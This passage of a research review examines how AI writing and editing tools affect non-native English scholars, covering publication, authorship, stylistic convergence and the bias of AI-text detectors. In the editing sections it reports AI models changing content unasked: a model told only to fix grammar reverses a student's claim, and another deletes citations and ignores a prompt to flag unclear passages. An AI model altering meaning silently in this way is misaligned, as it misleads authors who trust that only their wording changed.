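Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers, those with the most complex abstracts were the least likely. This pattern held in all three archives and after adjusting for field and month of posting. It also appeared in 28,000 reviewer reports on 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, where more complex AI-assisted papers received lower scores. In the supplement, Kusumegi and colleagues found that promotional words were associated with success in papers without signs of AI use and with failure in AI-assisted ones. The contrast between the two groups was weak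 when complexity was measured by sentence length alone, so vocabulary drives most of the effect.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that fluent, complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Before LLMs, writing such prose took time and command of a subject, so editors could treat it as a rough sign of care. Now that anyone can produce it in seconds, editors can no longer use it to tell careful work from careless work.

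Their data fit other explanations too. Complexity within the AI-assisted group may partly reflect how much of the text a model wrote, and authors who delegate everything may take less care with their research. Reviewers may also recognize AI-sounding prose and mark it down whatever the quality of the study. In that case the reversal would partly reflect reviewers' suspicion, and a scholar who had an LLM translate a sound paper would be penalized. The team checked that AI-assisted abstracts were more complex for both Asian-named and white authors, but it did not test whether the penalty for complexity was the same for both.

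Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on reputation and institution if prose no longer helps them judge a paper. This would most hurt scholars at lower-ranked universities in non-English-speaking countries, who have adopted AI writing tools the most and stood to gain the most from them. A biologist in Bogotá whose abstract now reads as well as one from Stanford would lose that benefit if the editor sorted submissions by university.

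The study contains no data on editors' decisions, so the shift to prestige remains a forecast. Editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose could instead look harder at methods and data, which would help authors whose English used to count against them. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest using specialized AI reviewers to check claims and flag inconsistent methods.

The limited evidence on journal prestige does not yet show harm from AI use. Filimonovic and colleagues scored each journal by its 2019 SCImago rank, which counts citations to a journal and gives more weight to those from prestigious journals. In countries whose languages are distant from English, the average journal rank of AI-assisted authors had improved by 2.3% by 2025, relative to matched authors. It did not change significantly in English-speaking countries. The difference between the two groups of countries was about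 3.3 percentage points.

That improvement is small and may not be robust. Across all countries, the average gain was about 1%, and it was not significant when the team identified AI use only from single-author articles. Authors' best journal of the year improved by 5%, while their worst fell by 3%. Much of this spread arises because publishing more papers tends to widen the range between an author's best and worst journals. With the number of papers held constant, the best journal still improved by 2.8%, but the decline in the worst was no longer significant.

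The journal ranks suggest that non-native authors who use AI are publishing in journals ranked at least as high as before. But none of these data include rejected manuscripts, so they do not show whether those authors face fewer rejections. No study here has compared acceptance rates by language group before and after ChatGPT.

### First authorship and citations

The clearest gain in *Conversion Without Redistribution* concerns first authorship. First authors usually did most of the work, and hiring committees give them the most credit. The researchers sampled 51,840 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. They compared communication and marketing, where they expected AI writing tools to matter most, with geometry and condensed matter physics, where they expected them to matter least.

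Relative to 2022, the share of first authors from poorer countries grew by 3.67 percentage points more in the prose-heavy fields than in the other two in 2023, and by 2.85 points more in 2024. Other outcomes were less stable from year to year:

| Outcome for authors from poorer countries | Annual results after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Share of first authors | 95% interval above zero in 2023 and 2024 |
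| Articles with at least one such author | Interval includes zero in both years |
| Share of corresponding authors | Interval includes zero in both years |
| Share of all authors on each article | Above zero in 2023, includes zero in 2024 |
| The same measures among the most-cited 10% of articles | Intervals include zero in both years |

When the researchers pooled the years, most of these outcomes showed significant gains, including authorship of highly cited articles. The annual results are a fairer test because pooling hides when the changes happened. If an interval includes zero, there may still have been a gain too small to detect with this sample.

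Even the first-author result is hard to attribute to AI. The gain was largest in 2023, when many of the articles must have been written or accepted before ChatGPT was of much use to their authors. If AI were the cause, the gain should have grown as more AI-assisted papers came out, as the output gains did in Filimonovic and colleagues' study. The result also rests on only four subfields. If marketing journals had begun to attract more authors from India or Indonesia for some other reason, the numbers would look the same. The researchers suggest that easier writing may have changed who drafts a paper and therefore who is listed first, but they have no data on how teams made that choice.

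Filimonovic and colleagues left citations out of their analysis because papers published since 2023 have had too little time to collect many. They do report a study by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, which compared individual preprints. Those written with ChatGPT drew more views and downloads, but they did not get more citations or end up in better journals.

AI could also spread recognition by changing what researchers read and cite. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million visits to arXiv papers to compare people who came through Bing with those who came through Google, before and after Bing added an AI chatbot in February 2023. Bing's users moved towards newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted AI writing tools also cited works that were on average 0.38 years newer and had 2.3% less citation impact.

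If AI tools lead readers away from the best-known papers, scholars outside the leading universities might benefit. But the drop in citation impact may only reflect age, because Kusumegi and colleagues counted citations as of July 2024, and newer papers had had less time to gather them. The team also did not examine who wrote the newly discovered papers, so the extra attention may have gone to little-known Americans as easily as to little-known Colombians.

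The gain in first authorship is therefore the only sign of a narrower recognition gap, and it is a gain for authors from poorer countries, including several where English is an official language. The available studies show no citation gain for AI-assisted papers and no stable citation gain for authors from poorer countries.

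## What AI editing does to an author's style and ideas

In the few trials that checked the edits one by one, AI tools made far more changes than a human editor would, and many of the changes did not improve the text. Paper and citation counts do not show whether AI editing improves a manuscript or what else it changes.

### How good the edits are

*Will ChatGPT's Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field* (Lingard, Chandritilake and colleagues, 2023) was an early warning about AI editing. Lingard is a writing scholar, and her six co-authors were medical education researchers whose first languages were Sinhala, Dutch, German, Indonesian, Spanish and French. In late 2023 they gave the free version of ChatGPT 17 paragraphs from their own drafts to edit. Lingard judged that many of its edits only swapped synonyms, such as "concerning" for "regarding", and that some made the prose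 more pompous, such as "on a global scale" for "worldwide". Splitting long sentences in two improved them, but ChatGPT usually left overloaded sentences alone. It made ten changes to one sentence but reported only two of them.

The six researchers struggled to tell good edits from bad ones. One would have accepted two of nine changes. Another did not know whether "moreover" and "furthermore" differed. She also suspected that ChatGPT had confused "system" with "framework", which meant different things in her research.

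August and colleagues later compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the free version of Grammarly and a professional copyeditor. They used GPT-4o as of October 2024, in a private version that the University of Michigan runs. Each edited the same eight paragraphs, one from each main section of two draft papers on sexual and reproductive health by Ugandan researchers. The team classified every correction and judged whether each readability change helped.

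| | GPT-4o | Copyeditor | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to readability | 83 | 21 | 5 |
| Better than the original | 51 (61%) | 19 (90%) | 2 |
| No better or worse | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Worse than the original | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Unclear passages flagged for the author | 0 | 7 | 0 |

GPT-4o made more than twice as many improvements as the copyeditor, in seconds and at no cost to the author. But accepting all its changes would also have made 12 passages worse and removed ten pieces of key information, such as citations and a table reference deleted from one of the papers. Although prompted to point out unclear passages instead of revising them, it flagged none. An editor who rewrites an unclear passage has to guess what it means, and an author with weak English is the least likely to notice a wrong guess.

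Both teams judged the edits themselves and looked at only a few paragraphs. They did not test whether the edited papers did better with journals. The models they tested are two and three years old, and newer ones may make fewer pointless changes.

### Measuring convergence

If authors everywhere use the same few models, their prose may become more alike. Researchers test this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which they calculate by scaling both lists to length 1, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For example, if an embedding had only two numbers and a typical American abstract was at (0.8, 0.6), a draft at (0, 1) would have a similarity to it of 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. If editing moved the draft to (0.6, 0.8), the similarity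 would rise to 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

The largest study of this kind, *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025), covers 5.65 million English-language articles from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author at an institution in a non-English-speaking country. The team used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to turn each title and abstract into 768 numbers. They used these numbers to calculate each article's average similarity to all the articles from the same field and year whose authors worked only in the United States.

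The researchers counted an article as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained a marker word whose use in that field had at least quadrupled since 2021. Compared with other articles in the same journal and year, the AI-assisted ones moved closer to the American benchmark by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024, relative to 2022. The two groups had not diverged between 2021 and 2022. The result was similar when the benchmark included only American articles from 2021, so it does not depend on American authors adopting the same tools.

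The shift is tiny. Average similarity was already 0.82, and the 2024 change is little more than a tenth of the standard deviation between articles. The shift was larger for authors who probably needed more help with English. Among articles whose authors all worked in one country, similarity rose by about 0.005 by 2024 if the country's language was far from English and by 0.004 if it was closer. In 2023 the increases were 0.003 and 0.001. Similarity also rose more for teams from a single country than for international ones.

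The true effect of AI could be larger. The marker words flagged only 6% of the sample, and other estimates of AI use are far higher, so many articles in the comparison group must also have had AI help. But different authors used these words in 2022 and 2024, so some of the change may reflect who was writing rather than the effect of AI.

It is also unclear what the articles were converging on. An abstract can score higher just by becoming more generic, because its average similarity to a large set of articles depends on how close it is to the middle of that set. The team did not try a benchmark from another country, which might have shown whether the articles were moving towards American English or towards bland academic prose in general. Embeddings also reflect subject matter. In the life sciences, similarity to American articles fell in 2023, probably because COVID-19 research, which had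 made everyone's topics more alike, was receding. Comparing articles within the same journal and year reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Grammar, rhetoric and content

Texts can become more alike in their grammar, in their rhetoric (how a writer addresses readers, qualifies claims and builds an argument) or in their content. Correcting grammatical errors does an author's work no harm, but removing a claim or an example may harm it greatly. A single similarity score cannot distinguish these three kinds of change.

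*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each spent their whole lives in their own country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, and others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

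With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Indians' writing shifted more toward unaided American writing than Americans' writing did toward unaided Indian writing. Both groups finished about a third faster.

Better grammar does not explain the convergence. If the AI had mainly corrected the Indians' English, a grammar checker should have found a larger drop in errors in their texts than in the Americans'. Errors fell by a similar amount in both groups, and the drop was statistically significant only for the Americans.

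The emails asking for leave are the best evidence of a change in style, because they did not mention food or festivals. A program trained to guess the writer's nationality was right for 83% of the emails written without AI and 60% of those written with it. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

The suggestions may also have affected content. For favourite food, the model always suggested pizza or sushi first, and for festivals it always suggested Christmas. No Indian who wrote unaided chose sushi, but three who saw suggestions did. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described religious details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. These numbers are too small to show that the suggestions changed anyone's choices. Autocomplete can also influence a sentence before the writer has finished it,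 whereas a scholar who uses AI to polish a complete draft has already decided what to say.

*The Cost of Perfect English* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) had four models polish complete drafts of 106 argumentative essays by Chinese university students. Words that involve the reader, such as "we" and "you", appeared about 17 times per 1,000 words in the originals and between two and five times after editing. Rhetorical questions also became rarer. Gemini 1.5 halved the number of hedges such as "perhaps", while DeepSeek added a few. The Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, cut words like "we" and "you" about as heavily as the American ones did.

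Liu and Zhu conclude that AI erases the students' rhetorical identities. However, they prompted the models to follow the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse", and a human editor with the same instruction would also have removed many uses of "you". They had no essays by native speakers for comparison, so they could not tell whether the models treated Chinese writers differently.

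AI editing seems to affect native speakers in much the same way. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who had an AI model write much of the text used half as many pronouns as people who wrote alone. They also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Participants who used AI only for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without AI. Since participants chose how to use the tool, the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with.

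Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The students' own revisions usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. AI editing therefore makes native speakers' prose more impersonal too, but non-native authors use it more, so their prose probably changes more.

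### Traces of a first language

Even fluent scholars leave hints of their first language in their English. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) tested whether those hints are fading. They trained language models to predict an author's background from an abstract, with American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean as the options. The test set had 50 computational linguistics papers for each language in each of three periods.

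The better model was right for 73% of papers published up to 2015, 65% of those from 2016 to 2022 and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Only the first drop was statistically significant, so most of the decline came before ChatGPT. That first drop coincided with the spread of better machine translation, including the system Google introduced in 2016.

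When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the oldest abstracts, the model's accuracy fell from 73% to about 48%. They regard this drop as an upper bound, because most authors don't use AI to rewrite a whole abstract. The rewriting also affected native speakers' abstracts. The model correctly identified 56% of the British abstracts before the rewriting but only 11% afterwards, and it misclassified many of them as American.

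The trend also varied by language. The share of Japanese abstracts that the model recognized fell from 72% before 2016 to 30% from 2023 onwards, while the share of Chinese abstracts fell only from 92% to 86%. Utami and Sasano speculate that Chinese researchers use domestic AI models that leave more of the original style. The evidence that DeepSeek edits much as ChatGPT does counts against this. The model may instead have recognized some papers by their subject, since a paper about processing Chinese text is likely to have Chinese authors.

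European authors' use of articles such as "the" in the abstracts fell sharply after 2022, towards the lower level typical of East Asian authors, so the abstracts did not simply become more like native English. The drop fits a shift towards a style that AI models tend to produce and that is not native to any group of authors. It also supports the suspicion that the convergence in the Basel study was partly towards generic prose.

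### Changes to meaning and novelty

AI editing can also change what a text claims. In one of the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used, the student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked only to correct grammar, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, reversed the claim, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An author skimming the edited version could easily miss the change. The models had also received an expert's comments on each draft, including comments on its content, so this was not a pure test of grammar correction.

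Such errors may be rare. According to Nature Asia's press summary *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three older models rewrite thousands of texts, including academic papers, essays and social media posts. In 87% of cases, the rewrite scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original, while the variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. A rewrite can score this high even if it reverses the meaning of one sentence, so the result supports only the narrower conclusion that AI rewriting usually keeps the gist and removes much of the variety in style.

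Polishing may also make research look less original. Safari and Babaei measured the novelty of 13,847 articles published in 44 information systems journals from 2020 to 2025. They compared embeddings of titles and abstracts, defining novelty as an article's distance from the ten most similar articles of the previous two years. Before 2023, articles from non-English-speaking countries were about 0.20 standard deviations more novel than those from English-speaking countries. That lead then nearly disappeared, shrinking by 0.176 standard deviations, or about seven percentile points.

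The simplest explanation is that AI led these authors to frame their work in more familiar ways, but measured novelty could also have fallen because AI made their phrasing more conventional, even if their ideas stayed the same. Unusual English can make an abstract appear less similar to others, so some of the earlier lead may have come from phrasing. Safari and Babaei say that their method cannot fully separate ideas from wording. They also had no data on who used AI, and the result was not statistically significant among authors who published in both periods. Because they measured novelty relative to other articles in the same year, they could not tell whether the field as a whole had become less original.

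The evidence that AI makes style more uniform is much stronger than the evidence that it narrows scholars' ideas. A separate concern is that AI suggestions can shift a writer's opinions.

### Relief from a norm or loss of a voice

The Basel team sees AI as a partial equalizer because authors can now meet the norms of English-language journals without paying an editor or relying on favours. On this view, authors lose little by adopting the standard style, since it was arbitrary and human editors were already steering them towards it, and a Korean chemist benefits if she avoids a rejection over her prepositions. The team also suggests that a wider range of contributors could bring new ideas into science.

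Li and He (2026), by contrast, warn in *AI writing tools could lead scholars from low-income countries*, a letter to *Nature*, that scholars from these countries may end up removing what is distinctive about their own writing. *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025), a guest post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, traces the risk to training data that come mainly from Western, English-language sources and could marginalize other scholarly traditions. Scholars who study varieties of English around the world discuss the same worry in *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026). One of them fears that working with AI makes it harder to find her voice as a writer. She also rewords sentences that contain "delve" or "underscore" so that reviewers will not think AI wrote them, which takes up some of the time that AI saves.

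How much an author loses depends on the field. The value of a chemistry paper lies mostly in its results, so few readers would mind if AI changed the wording. In philosophy or cultural studies, the choice of words is often part of the argument, and a smoother synonym may change the claim. The loss also depends on the author's English. One of Lingard's co-authors, a French speaker, noticed that ChatGPT wrote "regrettably" where she would have kept "unfortunately", so she could change it back. An author who cannot tell the difference has to accept the AI's wording. Scholars with weaker English, who save the most time with AI, therefore also have the least control over what it does to their prose.

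### Writing and reading in one's own language

Both views assume that the paper has to be in English. *AI writing tools will not fix academia's language discrimination problem* (Times Higher Education, September 2023) proposed that academics write in whichever language they prefer and that AI translate the results for readers. *AI-mediated translation presents two possible futures for academic publishing* (Amano, Bowker and Burton-Jones, 2025) develops this idea and compares it with the more likely alternative.

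In the first of two proposed futures, journals continue to publish in English, and researchers with limited English use AI to translate their manuscripts and the papers they read. Journals would have to change little, and translation to and from English is usually better than translation between other languages. But the cost of the tools and the consequences of mistranslation would fall only on people not fluent in English. Other languages could also continue to lose ground in science, until they lacked words for new concepts and researchers could no longer easily discuss their work with the public at home.

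Journals could publish papers in any language, and editors, reviewers and readers could use AI to translate them. A Japanese team could submit a paper in Japanese, receive one review written in Spanish and another in Chinese, and read both in Japanese. An editor could handle the paper in Arabic. The authors' own wording would remain on record, so a reader who doubted a translation could check it. Native English speakers would also have to rely on translation and would be affected by its errors.

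Amano, Bowker and Burton-Jones prefer this second future, but they see several obstacles. Researchers may not look for papers in unfamiliar languages, or may judge them less fairly. AI translation is poor for languages with little training data, so authors who write in them could face a new disadvantage. Search engines would need to find papers across languages. The biggest obstacle may be career incentives. As long as committees count mainly English-language papers, a Japanese biologist who published in Japanese would risk her next job, however good the translation was. They therefore suggest that journals begin by experimenting with a few languages.

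## How AI detectors misjudge human writing by non-native authors

Some scholars reword sentences containing "delve" for fear that a reviewer will think AI wrote their prose. Universities use AI detectors to make this judgement automatically on student essays, and some journals and conferences use them on submissions. A false positive, in which a detector labels human writing as AI-written, can lead to rejection or an accusation of misconduct. If these errors mainly affect non-native authors, detectors bring back part of the disadvantage that AI writing tools remove.

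### From text to verdict

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. An LLM gives every possible next word a probability, and a program can look up the probabilities of the words that an author actually chose. Suppose that in the sentence "The results are clear" the model gives "the" a probability of 0.1, "results" 0.02, "are" 0.5 and "clear" 0.1, each based on the words before it. Perplexity turns these numbers into a single score:

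perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The four probabilities multiply to 0.0001, so the perplexity is 0.0001^(−1/4), or 10. This means the sentence is as hard to predict as one where the model must choose among ten equally likely words each time. If the author had written "luminous" instead of "clear", and the model had given it a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be about 56.

LLMs favour probable words, so AI text usually has low perplexity. A perplexity-based detector flags every text that scores below a threshold. Human and AI scores overlap, so any threshold produces errors. With a threshold of 12, the detector misses an AI text that scores 15. Raising the threshold to 20 would catch that text but also flag more people who write plainly.

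Low perplexity does not prove that a machine wrote a text. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) reports that several detectors flagged the United States Constitution as AI-written in 2023. The Constitution appears so often online that a language model can easily predict its words.

Writing in a second language can raise or lower perplexity. Authors with a smaller vocabulary choose common words, which lowers it. Spelling and grammar mistakes raise it, because a model gives a misspelt word a very low probability. Which effect is stronger depends on the writer and the language.

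The score of a short text also depends heavily on a few word choices. Swapping "clear" for "luminous" multiplies the perplexity of the four-word sentence by more than five, but the same swap in a 300-word text would raise it by only about 2%. Hao (2026) reports in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that detectors of every kind become much less accurate on short answers. Hao works at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language.

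### Trained classifiers

The most common type of detector is now a trained classifier. Its developers collect texts they know to be human- or AI-written, and a program adjusts its internal weights until it can tell the two sets apart. The program then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and many tools flag a text as AI-written if it scores at least 0.5.

Hao describes two detector designs. In the first, developers choose the features, such as measures of grammar, vocabulary or perplexity, and a classifier learns how much weight to give each. In the second, they train a language model directly on the raw texts, and it finds its own features. The second design is usually slightly more accurate, but even its developers struggle to explain its classifications, and it can fail on unfamiliar kinds of writing.

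A classifier learns whatever separates its training texts, including accidents of formatting. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained one to detect AI text in Czech. It correctly recognized 72% of essays by native-speaking pupils as human, but only 52% of essays by foreign learners. This apparent bias depended on non-breaking spaces in the pupils' files, which are invisible characters that keep two words on the same line. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the figure for the pupils fell to 42%, below the figure for the learners.

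If most of a detector's human training examples come from native speakers, non-native prose may resemble neither the human nor the AI examples, making the detector's classification unpredictable. *Who Writes What* (2025) warns that limited training data could bias detectors in this way.

Classifiers also go out of date. Hao trained a separate detector on essays from each of seven OpenAI models. Detectors trained on GPT-4 and similar models mostly recognized essays from the other models in that group but did poorly on essays from GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all seven models recognized essays from each of them. Vendors therefore have to keep retraining their products, and a measured error rate applies only to the version that researchers tested.

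### Seven detectors in 2023

The idea that detectors discriminate against non-native authors comes largely from one experiment. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14).

On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested that limited vocabulary caused the misjudgments.

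To test this, the team had ChatGPT replace words in the TOEFL essays so that they sounded more like a native speaker's. The average share of essays flagged fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. Changing vocabulary alone could therefore reverse many of the detectors' classifications. Absurdly, the detectors became less likely to flag the TOEFL essays after an AI had edited them.

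The same weakness makes it easier for cheats to avoid detection. The team had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays from scratch, and the best detector caught all of them. When the team then asked ChatGPT to revise the essays in more literary language, no detector caught more than 13%.

Only one part of the study concerned research papers. The team measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores, but the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.035). The team did not report whether detectors flagged any of these abstracts.

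The main comparison has several weaknesses:

- It covers fewer than 200 essays, and all the non-native ones came from a single forum.
- Foreigners sitting an English exam and American schoolchildren differ in age, task and topic as well as in first language, and any of these could affect a detector.
- Exam essays are short and unedited, whereas research papers are long and several people have usually revised them.
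- Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019.

The 56-percentage-point gap is too large to be chance, but it comes from running early-2023 detectors on exam essays. Researchers have since tested whether it also appears in other languages, on other kinds of text and with newer detectors.

### Tests in Czech and on the GRE

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment in Czech. They compared 450 essays by foreign learners with 450 essays of similar length by native-speaking pupils, and 29 essays by highly proficient foreigners with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18. The foreign learners' essays had *higher* perplexity, typically about 32 against 24 for the pupils. Czech words change their endings far more than English ones do, so learners make more mistakes, which raised perplexity more than their simpler vocabulary lowered it.

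The team then tested a detector that counts words, a fine-tuned language model and a commercial product called Plagramme. None consistently disadvantaged foreign writers. The word counter wrongly flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of the pupils', a difference that could be due to chance. An improved version of the language model flagged 33% of the learners' essays and 38% of the pupils', but among the smaller groups it flagged more of the foreigners' essays. Plagramme flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the pupils'. It flagged one essay by a native speaker and none by the proficient foreigners.

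This evidence is weaker for the first two detectors because they worked badly for everyone. The word counter flagged 80% of thesis abstracts that students wrote before ChatGPT existed. Also, most of the proficient foreigners were native speakers of other Slavic languages, which are close to Czech, so they were in a different position from a Chinese or Korean scholar writing in English.

In a side experiment, Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on the same English essays that Liang and colleagues had used in 2023. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays (21 of 91) and none of the American ones. The TOEFL figure is far below the 61.2% average for the seven detectors in the 2023 study, and about half the 48% for the best of them, but the gap between the two groups of essays is still large.

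Perplexity does not explain the remaining flags. The TOEFL essays were still more predictable under a newer language model, with a typical perplexity of about 12, compared with 20 for the American essays. A detector that flagged everything below 12 would have flagged about half of the TOEFL essays and 13% of the American ones. But Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else about the essays led to the flags. A detector that doesn't rely on perplexity can therefore still flag non-native writers more often than native ones.

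ETS researchers Jiang, Hao, Fauss and Li reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024, when they studied whether their own detectors of ChatGPT-written GRE essays were biased against non-native speakers. Yang Jiang, the lead author, says in an ETS video that the detectors identified AI essays with close to 100% accuracy. According to Hao, the study used a large dataset and showed that carefully developed detectors need not be biased.

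ETS sells the GRE, so it has an interest in showing that it can police the essays fairly. Unlike a journal, it also knows the questions in advance, supervises the candidates, and has many genuine essays by native and non-native speakers to train a detector on. A journal editor has to buy a general-purpose detector and use it on papers about any topic. The GRE result shows that developers can avoid the bias, but each product still needs its own test.

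### Current detectors on unaided writing

The clearest measurements use texts that people wrote before ChatGPT, since any that a detector flags as AI-written are almost certainly false positives. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two leading commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each application included at least five essays of 250 to 500 words.

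Both products can label a text "human", "AI" or "mixed", and GPTZero also reports how confident its verdict is. The share of false positives depended on which labels the researchers counted as a flag:

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020–2022 | Essays flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 29.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 53.7% |
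| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 23.2% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 34.5% |

Almost everything in the first column is an error, because the last of those application deadlines fell one day after ChatGPT's release. The stricter settings made very few errors but missed many essays that AI had probably written in part. A university that also acts on "mixed" labels will catch more of those essays but also accuse several times as many innocent applicants.

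Isley and colleagues found no evidence that detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, at a higher rate. This is the best direct evidence on current detectors and non-native writers, but it has limits. At the strictest settings, the detectors wrongly flagged at most a few dozen applicants, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between groups. Applicants to a competitive American master's programme also tend to write good English, so the result may not hold for less fluent writers.

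Other recent tests also found low false positive rates, but they did not compare language groups. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any, although one with a true false positive rate of 1% would also flag none about one time in twenty. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, or 0.01%.

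The cheaper or less well-known tools perform much worse. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested GPTZero and two other popular web tools, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT, on 72 journal abstracts published by 2021. Half had authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, and half had authors in countries where English is neither an official language nor widely spoken. When Pratama mixed the originals with AI-written abstracts, DetectGPT classified only 55% correctly, despite its claimed accuracy of 99%.

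The studies that report false positives for both native and non-native writers give these figures:

| Detector and texts | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven detectors, English essays, 2023 | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Plagramme, the same English essays | 23.1% | 0% |
| Plagramme, Czech learners' and pupils' essays | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| GPTZero, journal abstracts | 0% | 0% |
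| ZeroGPT, journal abstracts | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| DetectGPT, journal abstracts | 36.1% | 27.8% |

ZeroGPT made more errors on native authors' abstracts and DetectGPT made more on non-native authors', but with 36 abstracts in each group, both differences could be due to chance. At least one of the three tools wrongly flagged 44% of the abstracts in each group, so an author whose editor tries several free detectors runs a high risk of being wrongly flagged, whatever their first language. GPTZero made no errors, but a tool with a true error rate of up to about 8% could easily make none in 36 abstracts.

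Some of these abstracts may have been written with software help. In PeerJ's *Review History* (2025) for the paper, a reviewer pointed out that Grammarly and early GPT-based tools already existed in 2021, but doubted that this had affected the results.

Open-source detectors vary even more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 documents that non-native authors had sent to a professional editing company, each paired with a native-speaking editor's revision. On documents from 2018 to 2022, the false-positive rates of thirteen detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Four that rely on simple word statistics such as perplexity flagged nearly everything. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same text, flagged almost nothing.

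Some of that spread comes from the design of the test. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a score from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, though a different threshold might have suited some detectors better. They also included no AI-written documents, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly. Because every author was a non-native speaker, the study cannot show whether native authors would have been flagged less often.

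One study shows that human editing can change a detector's verdict. After professional editing, the false-positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for the detector Fast-DetectGPT but fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for another, MAGE. Heavier editing generally moved scores further in the same direction. A Korean author who pays for an editor might therefore become more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector the journal uses. One of the three researchers works at the company that supplied the documents, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the comparison is fair because it pairs the unedited and edited versions of each document.

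Turnitin, whose software many universities already use to find plagiarism, is harder to assess because neither the 2023 study nor Isley, Pratama or Karr and their colleagues tested it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that, after the 2023 study, the company said its detector flagged non-native authors significantly more often only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Even if the company's claim is correct, it would not protect an author whose journal checks only the abstract, since most abstracts are shorter than 300 words.

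The 2023 finding therefore no longer describes the best commercial detectors. On their strict settings, GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flagged well under 1% of the unaided essays in the largest test. Neither comparison by language background found that GPTZero flagged non-native writers more often. The finding still holds in a weaker form for Plagramme on short English essays, and perhaps for other tools that nobody has tested this way.

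It is still uncertain how detectors treat authors with weak English. Published abstracts have already passed reviewers and often an editor, and successful students write better than most second-language speakers. The text most like the 2023 essays is a first draft written without AI by a scholar who struggles with English. Park and colleagues ran open-source detectors on a very large set of unedited manuscripts by non-native authors, but none of these tests of GPTZero or Pangram included a large sample of such first drafts.

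### Language help marked as AI authorship

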